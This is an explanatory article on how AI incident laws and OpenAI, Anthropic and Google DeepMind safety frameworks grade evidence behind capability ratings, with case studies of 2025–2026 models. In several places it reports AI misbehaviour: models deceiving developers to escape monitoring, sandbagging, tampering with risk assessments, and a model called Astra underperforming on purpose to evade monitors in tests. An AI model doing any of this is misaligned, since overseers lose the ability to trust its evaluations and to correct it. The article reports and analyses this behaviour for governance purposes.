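Severity and evidence have separate roles in the EU's rule. The kind of harm sets the deadline and, for deaths, lowers the standard of proof, but weak evidence never moves a death into a less serious category. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. On the European Commission's draft forms, providers give the likely cause at the start and the definitive cause in the final report. Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters also mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown.

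In California, an event can be reportable before it has harmed anyone. The state's "critical safety incidents" include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials then have to judge whether the evidence shows a danger, as well as what happened, much as they would when rating a model.

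The public may learn little from either law. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU has no mandate to combine or publish the reports it receives and that California's law doesn't require public disclosure, so most researchers still rely on news stories.

### More harm or more reports?

A rise in news stories about AI incidents can mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists are more interested in them. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compare counting these stories to tracking a disease, where case numbers also depend on how many people doctors test.

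Chatbots and self-harm are an extreme example. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. A language model counted 2 cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two broad summaries, one based on OpenAI's figures for users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts. Their separate estimate from usage data rose by a factor of only 1.7, from about 2.4 million conversations to about 4 million.

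Late reports also distort trends, because the most recent months tend to look safer than they were. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles and found an average reporting delay of 170 days.

Abraham and colleagues propose that experts place each type of incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". They explain that incidents in the first phase may have occurred even though there is no evidence of them. The phase's name makes this clearer than a severity of 0 would. But like IARC's Group 3, the phase doesn't distinguish a thorough search from no search at all.

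Readers can overrate evidence. For example, in 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

### A confidence tier from the weakest input

Mengesha and colleagues' framework gives a trend in harm and a separate confidence level. An analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates, for two periods, the harm and the exposure, which is the opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Each estimate gets a tier based on the evidence behind it.

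| Tier | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a direct measurement from an authoritative source | high |
| 2 | a combination of partial or indirect sources | medium |
| 3 | a range from experts, where no usable figures exist | low |
| 4 | none good enough, so the analyst abstains | unclassifiable |

Tier 4 applies when experts can't agree or when the highest figure in their plausible range is more than 100 times the lowest.

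The analyst next compares the growth of harm with the growth of exposure. If exposure is rising, the trend is "Escalating" when harm per unit of exposure is also rising and "Mitigating" when it is falling. If exposure is falling, the trend is "Concentrating" when harm per unit is rising and "Receding" when it is falling. Confidence in the result is the lower of the confidence levels for harm and exposure.

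In one case, Mengesha and colleagues ask whether self-driving vehicles in the United States are causing more injuries and property damage per mile. Companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency, which recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. These reports are a Tier 1 source, so confidence in the harm estimate is high.

Nobody publishes a complete count of miles for the same years. For 2024, Mengesha and colleagues interpolated between an industry association's totals and got about 57 million miles. For 2025, they started from mileage milestones for Waymo, the largest operator. They estimated Waymo's share of all self-driving miles at the average of 49 and 68 percent, which gave about 187 million miles industry-wide. These are Tier 2 estimates, with medium confidence.

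Crashes rose by a factor of 1.9 and miles by a factor of 3.3, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4 crashes per million miles. The result is "Mitigating", with medium confidence. That result doesn't depend much on the guess about Waymo's share of the miles. If Waymo drove 68 percent of them, the industry total for 2025 would be about 137 million miles, and the crash rate would still have fallen, to about 7.5 per million.

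Rating confidence by the weakest input keeps the good crash records from obscuring the rough mileage figures, as averaging the two could. Low confidence also doesn't make the harm look smaller, as it would in a score that discounts harm for weak evidence. But the harm figure only counts crashes, so a fatal crash would add no more to it than one that dented a door. Most of the crashes damaged property rather than people. "Mitigating" can also sound too reassuring, because the number of crashes nearly doubled.

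The confidence level is coarse as well, because only the weakest input counts. Mengesha and colleagues also ran simulations to see how often errors in the estimates would change the result. In the crash case, they assumed that the crash counts were probably right to within a factor of 1.1 and the mileage to within a factor of 1.5, and "Mitigating" got a probability of 91 percent. For chatbots and self-harm, the result was also "Mitigating" with medium confidence, but the harm estimates were much rougher, with an assumed factor of 2, and the probability was only 59 percent. Both cases were rated medium confidence even though the crash case had one high and one medium input and the chatbot case had two medium ones.

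Mengesha and colleagues rated AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms "Unclassifiable" and gave no trend, although they thought attacks were probably increasing. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 between two 12-month periods, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflected changes in who supplied the data, and nobody knew how many attacks had failed. They suggested that governments might be able to settle the question, because financial firms report breaches to them directly.

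## How do frontier AI companies turn evidence into a capability level?

A company that has finished training a model must soon rate it, even if the evidence is poor, because it has to decide how to protect the model and whether to release it. An analyst rating an incident can decline when the evidence is poor, as Mengesha and colleagues did with cyberattacks on financial firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published rules for turning test results into a rating. The rules differ most in how they treat a model like Model B, whose test results are inconclusive.

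### OpenAI takes one merged score apart

OpenAI (2023) published its first rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It rated models low, medium, high or critical in four fields: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. In each field, a scorecard gave one rating for the model before safeguards and another for the model with them. To get the second rating, OpenAI reran its capability tests on the safeguarded model.

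A model that had learned to refuse dangerous questions would do badly on those tests, even though anyone who got round the refusals could still reach the knowledge. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), called this approach flawed. OpenAI now assesses capability in a Capabilities Report and protection in a separate Safeguards Report. The Capabilities Report is the new name for the scorecard, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The change separated what a model could do from how well its safeguards worked, which the old second rating had mixed, but it did not separate capability from evidence.

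OpenAI also dropped "low" and "medium" because those levels were not used in running the framework. A model is now rated High or Critical in a field, or gets no level. As with IARC's Group 3, a model can have no level after months of thorough tests or after a few quick ones.

### What "High" and "Critical" mean

OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks three fields. It rates a model High in a field if the model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

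| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole making of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
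| AI self-improvement | helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | does research better than any human scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Most of these definitions describe only capability and don't mention tests. Some compare the model with a fixed past baseline, which for biology is the tools available in 2021, so a model doesn't lose its level just because other chatbots have become equally helpful.

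Unlike the others, the last definition in the table depends partly on when evidence arrives. OpenAI calls the superhuman research scientist a leading indicator and the fivefold speed-up a lagging one. Because the speed-up has to be sustainable for several months, a company that relied on it could confirm the Critical level only well after the model had become that capable.

Evidence also affects which dangers get a level. OpenAI tracks a field only if the danger is plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and if suitable tests can measure the capability. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics without levels. Its reasons included the need for classified information to fully study nuclear weapons development and physical barriers such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. The move may well be reasonable, but the missing nuclear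 level doesn't mean OpenAI has found its models harmless in that field.

### From a test score to a verdict

OpenAI's testers try to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker could. They use its strongest settings, the best available software tools and a version that rarely refuses requests. But the company still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

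OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each one, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that shows the model may have reached a capability level. It can then check the results through "deep dives", which include laboratory trials, assessments by outside organisations and attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities.

OpenAI wants tests with few false alarms (high precision) and few missed dangers (high recall). It sets no minimum number of tasks, although a short test is bound to miss more dangers. Suppose the indicative threshold for a troubleshooting test is 50 percent and a model's true success rate is 60 percent. The model would score below the threshold about 2 percent of the time on a test of 100 tasks and about 32 percent of the time on a test of five.

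The scores go into the Capabilities Report, together with anything that should affect how people interpret them. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the report. It uses its judgment on all the available evidence, including how sound the test methods were, and can reach one of three outcomes:

- The model has crossed the threshold, so the group recommends the corresponding safeguards.
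- The model has not crossed the threshold. The group may conclude this if the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, and it may then recommend no further action.
- The group needs more evidence and recommends a deep dive.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

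Low automated scores can be enough for the group to clear a model, which is in tension with the rule about lower bounds. If a score shows only the least a model can do, a high score is good evidence that the model has crossed a threshold, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. OpenAI writes that it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments, but gives no margin or formula.

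None of the three outcomes fits a model whose capability level is still uncertain after a deep dive. The framework does let OpenAI start work on safeguards before a formal finding, when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. For one such case in August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) used the words "cannot rule out", which don't appear among the outcomes.

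OpenAI publishes the level without a confidence grade. This is odd, because its framework describes the advisory group as a source of varied perspectives "to evaluate the strength of evidence". OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each field and its reasons for releasing a model, though it may shorten or redact them. A reader could therefore learn from these details, but not from the levels alone, that Model A had 100 attempts and Model B had five.

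The framework treats the strength of safeguards in much the same way. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, argues that the sections on safeguards are a weak commitment because they generally leave out the level of assurance. The advisory group has to be "confident" that the safeguards reduce the risk enough, but OpenAI doesn't say how confident.

### The promised rewrite

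On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would change the framework. The company said it was tightening its safeguards because of the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and signs that a new model, Astra, might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the change as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023.

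In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But it still used the 2025 definitions when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and it had apparently not published a new version by early December. OpenAI also published two related documents. *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, includes rules on reporting safety incidents, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

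In August, OpenAI applied its strictest security to work on Astra because the model "may have" critical abilities, and it began to monitor every use of the model with software tools. It added these safeguards in response to an uncertain result, although its framework has no separate category for such results. The rewrite of the framework could make this a general rule by stating which safeguards a "may have" finding requires and when they end.

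### Anthropic's old burden of proof

Anthropic used to have an explicit rule for doubtful results. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Under the October 2024 version, a new model could keep its existing safeguards only if Anthropic showed that the model was far enough below the next capability threshold. If the company couldn't show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

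This is very close to the precautionary score, the highest level that the evidence does not rule out. Model B would have received the stronger safeguards because two days of testing could not show that it lacked the skill. Model E, which nobody had tested, would have received them too. But the safety level described the protection around a model rather than its abilities, so a model could be placed at ASL-3 either because it was proven to have a capability or because an attempt to rule one out had failed.

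The rule required good negative evidence, which is hard to produce. Anthropic's policy changelog (2026) lists several problems from the first year, including that some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought these tests were unlikely to have substantially understated what the models could do.

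Anthropic had also planned to keep a safety buffer, so that a model trained with about six times as much effective computing power as the one being assessed would still be safe. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish this. Anthropic admitted that its methods could not give confident predictions about the buffer and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

The testing schedule also affected the quality of the evidence. One round of tests finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. Anthropic then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush, which would improve the results but make them older on average.

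Showing that a model is below a capability threshold became harder as models improved. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. As an extra precaution, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk. A rating of "not crossed" does not show how close the judgment was, so Anthropic could express its doubt only in the accompanying text.

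### From safety levels to strong arguments

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. It still lists capability thresholds. Its recommendations for the industry used to assign a higher safety level at each one. Under the current recommendations, a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely.

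Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. An argument can instead use whatever evidence is available, but the company acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It would prefer that outsiders decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

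Under the old rule, Anthropic had to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability. The burden of proof is still on the developer, but a developer can now concede that the model has the ability and argue that safeguards will keep people from misusing it. A company could therefore make a strong argument for Model B without finding out whether the model can troubleshoot a failed experiment, provided that the safeguards would work even if it could.

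Developers need more evidence as the danger grows. One threshold covers AI systems that companies rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with disastrous effects later. When this risk is "merely plausible", the safety argument can be simple and rest mainly on what the systems cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, a developer will probably need some combination of restricted access, monitoring, tests of whether the systems can commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that the systems do not tend to deceive.

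Anthropic recommends the highest standard of evidence for systems that can automate AI research. By then, AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment and might be able to manipulate it. More tests would not necessarily strengthen the evidence, because the same system could have tampered with all of them. OpenAI's framework also covers sandbagging, which is when a model does worse in a test than in real conditions. If testers can't overcome it, OpenAI would use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

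Anthropic's demand for strong arguments is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following alone. For help with known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. It expects to keep meeting the recommended standard but doesn't guarantee it. The older term "ASL-3" therefore remains in use as a label for a set of safeguards.

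### Doubt inside the thresholds

Some of Anthropic's thresholds include the strength of evidence in their definitions. The threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress reaches twice its normal speed and it is "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause. Anthropic doesn't have to show that automation caused the speed-up, which would be hard because larger budgets or staff might also have contributed. But someone told only that the threshold had been met would not know whether the models could replace the researchers or were just one possible reason for faster progress.

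Twice the normal speed means two normal years of progress in one. If, in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined improvement is ninefold. At twice that speed, the improvement in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than 18-fold.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) referred to a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers found this ambiguous, since it could be understood as doubling researchers' productivity. That is a much lower bar, because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double the speed of progress. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the speed of progress.

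A more substantial revision in May raised the amount of help a model must be able to give to meet the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, but lowered the severity of the harm required. The February threshold covered models that could significantly help a team cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. The revised threshold covers models that can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and the potential catastrophe only has to be comparable to COVID-19.

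Anthropic revised the threshold to match the threat it was worried about, which is a good reason to change it. But such a revision could move a model across the threshold even if neither its abilities nor the evidence about them had changed. A rating therefore needs to state which version of the rules it used and whether the evidence has changed, so that readers don't mistake a change in the rules for a trend in capability.

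### Risk Reports

The 2026 policy also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic plans to publish every three to six months. Each covers all publicly available models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. It explains how the models' capabilities, the ways people might misuse them, and the safeguards relate to one another, and assesses the overall risk. Anthropic says the reports quantify risk across all its deployed models.

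This gives the company more room to explain its doubts than a safety level did. It also changes what is rated, because the conclusion is about the risk that a whole group of models poses with safeguards in place. Two reports could reach the same conclusion, one because the models were weak and the other because the safeguards were good. To compare capabilities, readers still need the findings for each model.

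Anthropic plans to have at least one independent expert review its reports once its models cross the threshold for automated research. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers. Outside reviewers can object to an overconfident argument, but they may expect different amounts of evidence unless they agree on a standard.

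### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" to check whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability, which its framework calls a critical capability level. Each evaluation has a separate alert threshold, set low enough that a model should trigger it before reaching the critical level.

The right alert threshold depends on how fast models improve between tests. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 80, models gain at most 10 points between rounds of testing, and poor elicitation may hide another 5. The alert threshold should then be 80 − 10 − 5 = 65. If progress doubles to 20 points between rounds, the threshold should fall to 55. The same model, with the same score of 60, would trigger an alert at the new threshold but not at the old one.

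An alert therefore prompts Google DeepMind to assess how near the model is to the critical level and plan a response. The label "alert threshold reached" has an advantage over a precautionary "High" because it conveys some of the doubt and doesn't sound like a finding that the model is dangerous.

But an alert does not measure the strength of the evidence. Two models that scored 66 would get the same alert even if one took a long, careful series of tests and the other a hurried one. Both might also be well past the critical level if the tests failed to bring out their abilities. The closer assessment has to determine whether they are.

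### The rules side by side

The companies could treat the same evidence about Model B differently. OpenAI's advisory group would have good reason to ask for a deep dive. Anthropic's old rule would have required stronger safeguards at once, but under its current approach the response would depend on whether the company could argue that the model was safe to use anyway. Google DeepMind's response would depend on whether three successes in five attempts were enough to trigger the alert.

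| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Anthropic, since February 2026 | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What defines the level? | the harm a model could help cause or carry out | capability thresholds, linked to levels of safeguards | thresholds for capability or use, some of which include "plausible" | the minimum abilities needed for severe harm |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | neither side clearly; the advisory group judges | the company had to show that the model was below the threshold | the developer should show that catastrophe is not significantly more likely | an alert obliges the company to look further |
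| What evidence is enough? | all the evidence together; low automated scores can clear a model | strong evidence that the model lacked the ability | a "strong argument", with higher standards for greater dangers | early warning tests, then a closer assessment |
| What is an undecided result called? | no fixed name; a deep dive may follow | no separate name; the company treated the model as over the threshold | no fixed name | "alert threshold reached", which also covers models that are merely close |
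| Does the level include a confidence grade? | no | no | no | no |

The companies don't grade the strength of their evidence, but all four sets of rules allow for weak evidence through margins, further tests or stronger safeguards. Outsiders can see more of this allowance in some sets of rules than in others, and none has a fixed place for reporting it alongside the capability level.

Other companies' rules have related gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 comparison that found OpenAI's ranking ambiguous, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52 percent.

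One of the most common gaps was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance, a stated limit on how likely a given harm may be. Without one, a company has no fixed way to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Suppose its assessors think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. It would be reasonable for one manager to release the model because it is probably below the threshold, and for another to hold it back because a 20 percent chance is too high. With a confidence grade, both managers would know how good the evidence was, but they would still need a rule for how much risk to accept.

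The comparison judged what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do. It came out before Anthropic replaced its safety levels, so its scores do not cover the "strong argument" approach. Each percentage combines many criteria, so a low total could reflect weak rules about evidence or weaknesses elsewhere.

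## What did the ratings of 2025 and 2026 rest on?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI twice used the word "Critical" in rating the model Astra on cyberattacks, with much better evidence the second time. In several other cases from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a model while admitting that they had not shown it needed them.

### Twenty-five days of testing

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, which it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. It called the tests preliminary and published no scores.

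On 1 September OpenAI wrote, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold." Two days later it released the model, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra "our first model to reach the Critical level", without the words "we believe".

OpenAI set out the evidence in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document it published with the model to report its tests and safeguards. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the test material had appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different old flaw and broke in through that one.

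OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra could not have memorised those, so finding and using them is better evidence of skill than the perfect score.

Beating an older model shows progress, but not that the new model has reached a threshold. The expert-led assessments came closer to testing one of the two ways a model can reach Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some standard tools. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not offer ideas or steer its research.

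Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the real product's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Without that check, OpenAI would have counted a success against a weaker target. In a separate test, Astra took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

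Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra, with mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Unlike OpenAI's expert-led tests, Irregular's had no access to the public internet.

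OpenAI did not name the products it attacked because their users may still be exposed, so outsiders can't tell how its "hardened" targets compare with Irregular's "fully hardened" ones. OpenAI said the rating reflected an ability to exploit unknown flaws across "many" systems, but described only two of its own expert-led attacks in detail. The evidence is far stronger than it was on 7 August, but OpenAI still relied on judgment for the last step to "Critical".

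### What "Critical" left out

| | 7 August | 1–3 September |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | "cannot rule out" Critical | believes Astra meets Critical |
| Published evidence | a mention of preliminary tests and expert assessments | benchmark scores, expert-led attacks on real software, Irregular's results |
| Development | paused work that lacked the new security controls; isolated test environments, encrypted the model and monitored all its work as an agent | had restarted a large training run on 28 August; still held back some smaller ones |
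| Release | no date; planned tests by governments and safety organisations | released Astra, with its advanced hacking abilities open to a small group of testers |

OpenAI paused work when it had weaker evidence of danger and went ahead with the release after the evidence became stronger. A reader given only the word "Critical" would probably expect the reverse. Between the two decisions, OpenAI worked on safeguards, and it judged that these reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. "Critical" describes what the model can do without such safeguards, so the label stayed the same as they improved.

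Some of the slowdown was unrelated to the rating, because OpenAI had paused certain training runs for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that break-in.

In the summary of Astra's system card, OpenAI says it "determined" that Astra reaches Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but not High in AI self-improvement. Using the same word for all three fields hides differences between the ratings. Later in the card, OpenAI explains that it rated Astra High in biology only as a precaution.

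The third finding has its own weakness, because low scores are less reassuring from a model that can hide that it is holding back. Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, below the score OpenAI had set as a sign of High capability. But in other tests, where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do badly on purpose without being caught. OpenAI did not report that Astra held back in the self-improvement tests.

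### "High" as a precaution

OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon. All four consist of written questions about laboratory work. OpenAI based the indicative threshold for each test on the performance of human experts.

| Subject of the test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
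| virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate, and Astra passed three of the four thresholds this way. Counting refusals as correct changes the outcome only for hands-on knowledge, where Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and refused or sidestepped 16. Excluding those 16 would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, which is also above the threshold, so the pass doesn't depend on assuming that all 16 answers would have been correct.

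OpenAI also thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, and that studies of people working in real laboratories could change its conclusion. It reported that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High". Astra's position in biology is a little like that of Model A, which did well in long tests of a skill that is only part of making a weapon.

In May 2025, Anthropic had less evidence about Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under its ASL-3 safeguards. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and was still evaluating whether the model required it.

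The evidence was mostly a comparison of Opus 4 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 did clearly better on harmless tasks that stood in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had already judged Sonnet 3.7 to be well below the threshold, so the comparison showed that Opus 4 was closer to the threshold but not how close it was.

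Anthropic had also made part of the decision in advance. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Readers could therefore learn little from the "ASL-3" rating about how Opus 4 had done in its tests. The protections included filters that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons and, according to Anthropic, more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

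In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out multi-step tasks on a computer. OpenAI decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The model's safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review. OpenAI used almost the same wording when it rated GPT-5.

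In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had judged its predecessor "very capable" in the field but not High. For the new model, OpenAI again lacked "definitive evidence" but could not rule out "the possibility that it may be capable enough to reach the threshold". OpenAI added monitoring and limited the most advanced uses to trusted customers.

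Readers can infer little from these phrases about how likely it is that a model has reached the level. A company could lack definitive evidence when it is 95 percent sure, and it could be unable to rule something out when it puts the chance at 5 percent. The phrases are still more informative than the label alone, but they are easily dropped when a rating is repeated. Fortune (2026) quoted both OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.3-Codex, which presented the rating as a precaution, and a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, which presented it as a finding by calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

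Readers are less likely to mistake a Google DeepMind alert for a finding. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical capability level.

### Two kinds of "low" at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, rates the risk that remains with safeguards in place. An article on the investment platform Webull reports that Anthropic rated the risk as low for both known and novel chemical and biological weapons, but emphasised substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. The two ratings are the same even though Anthropic was less sure of the one for novel weapons.

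These ratings rest on separate findings about capability. Anthropic treats Mythos 5, its most capable model at release, as able to help with known weapons, a level it calls CB-1, but judges that it has not reached CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. The CB-1 rating is at least partly a precaution. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop known weapons. Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version, with almost all biology questions blocked.

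The finding on CB-2 is also uncertain. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it held its judgment about novel weapons "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on the related Mythos 5.1 and found that most of the case rested on sessions in which people tried to get useful help from the model. These testers judged that the model lacked strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and a good sense of how reliable its advice was. Such sessions can reveal weaknesses that an exam would miss, but the results depend on who the testers are and how hard they try.

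Anthropic corrected its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low" because its models had been less well protected that month than it believed. The correction was unrelated to any model's abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic found no sign of misuse.

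Anthropic raised another rating purely as a precaution. In February, it had rated the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment as "very low". According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, its argument in August again supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Those incidents gave Anthropic good reason to trust its earlier argument less, but someone who read only the headline would think the models themselves had become more dangerous.

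Ratings didn't always reflect lower confidence. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for the automation of AI research stayed at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because Anthropic's best tests had become too easy for its models. The overall rating has no place for a statement of confidence, but Anthropic sometimes included one in the body of its report. For example, it called the expected harm from one type of hidden misalignment low, "with less confidence" than in its previous claim.

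### The cases side by side

The evidence grades below are rough judgments from what is public, since neither company assigned any.

| Model | Capability claimed | Company's conclusion | Evidence strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 threshold, weapons | could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | low: better than an older model, but by an unknown distance from the threshold |
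| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biology | no "definitive evidence" | low: OpenAI had not shown that novices would gain much |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | "cannot rule out" | low: OpenAI had not shown that the model reached the level |
| Mythos 5, 2026 | CB-1, known weapons | treats the model as having it | low: help for novices was "difficult to say" |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, 2026 | below CB-2, novel weapons | threshold not crossed, "with some uncertainty" | low to moderate: mostly people's failed attempts to get expert help |
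| Astra, 7 August 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | "cannot rule out" | low: a few days of preliminary tests |
| Astra, September 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | believes the threshold is met | fairly high: real attacks on hardened software, but mixed outside results |
| Astra, September 2026 | High, biology | High as a precaution | moderate: good scores on large written tests, but no proof of help in a laboratory |

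ChatGPT agent and Astra have the same label in biology, but the evidence for Astra has a higher grade in the table, mainly because of its published scores. A grade of "low" doesn't mean the company was wrong. OpenAI's August suspicion about Astra was right, according to the company's own later assessment.

### Astra in the headlines

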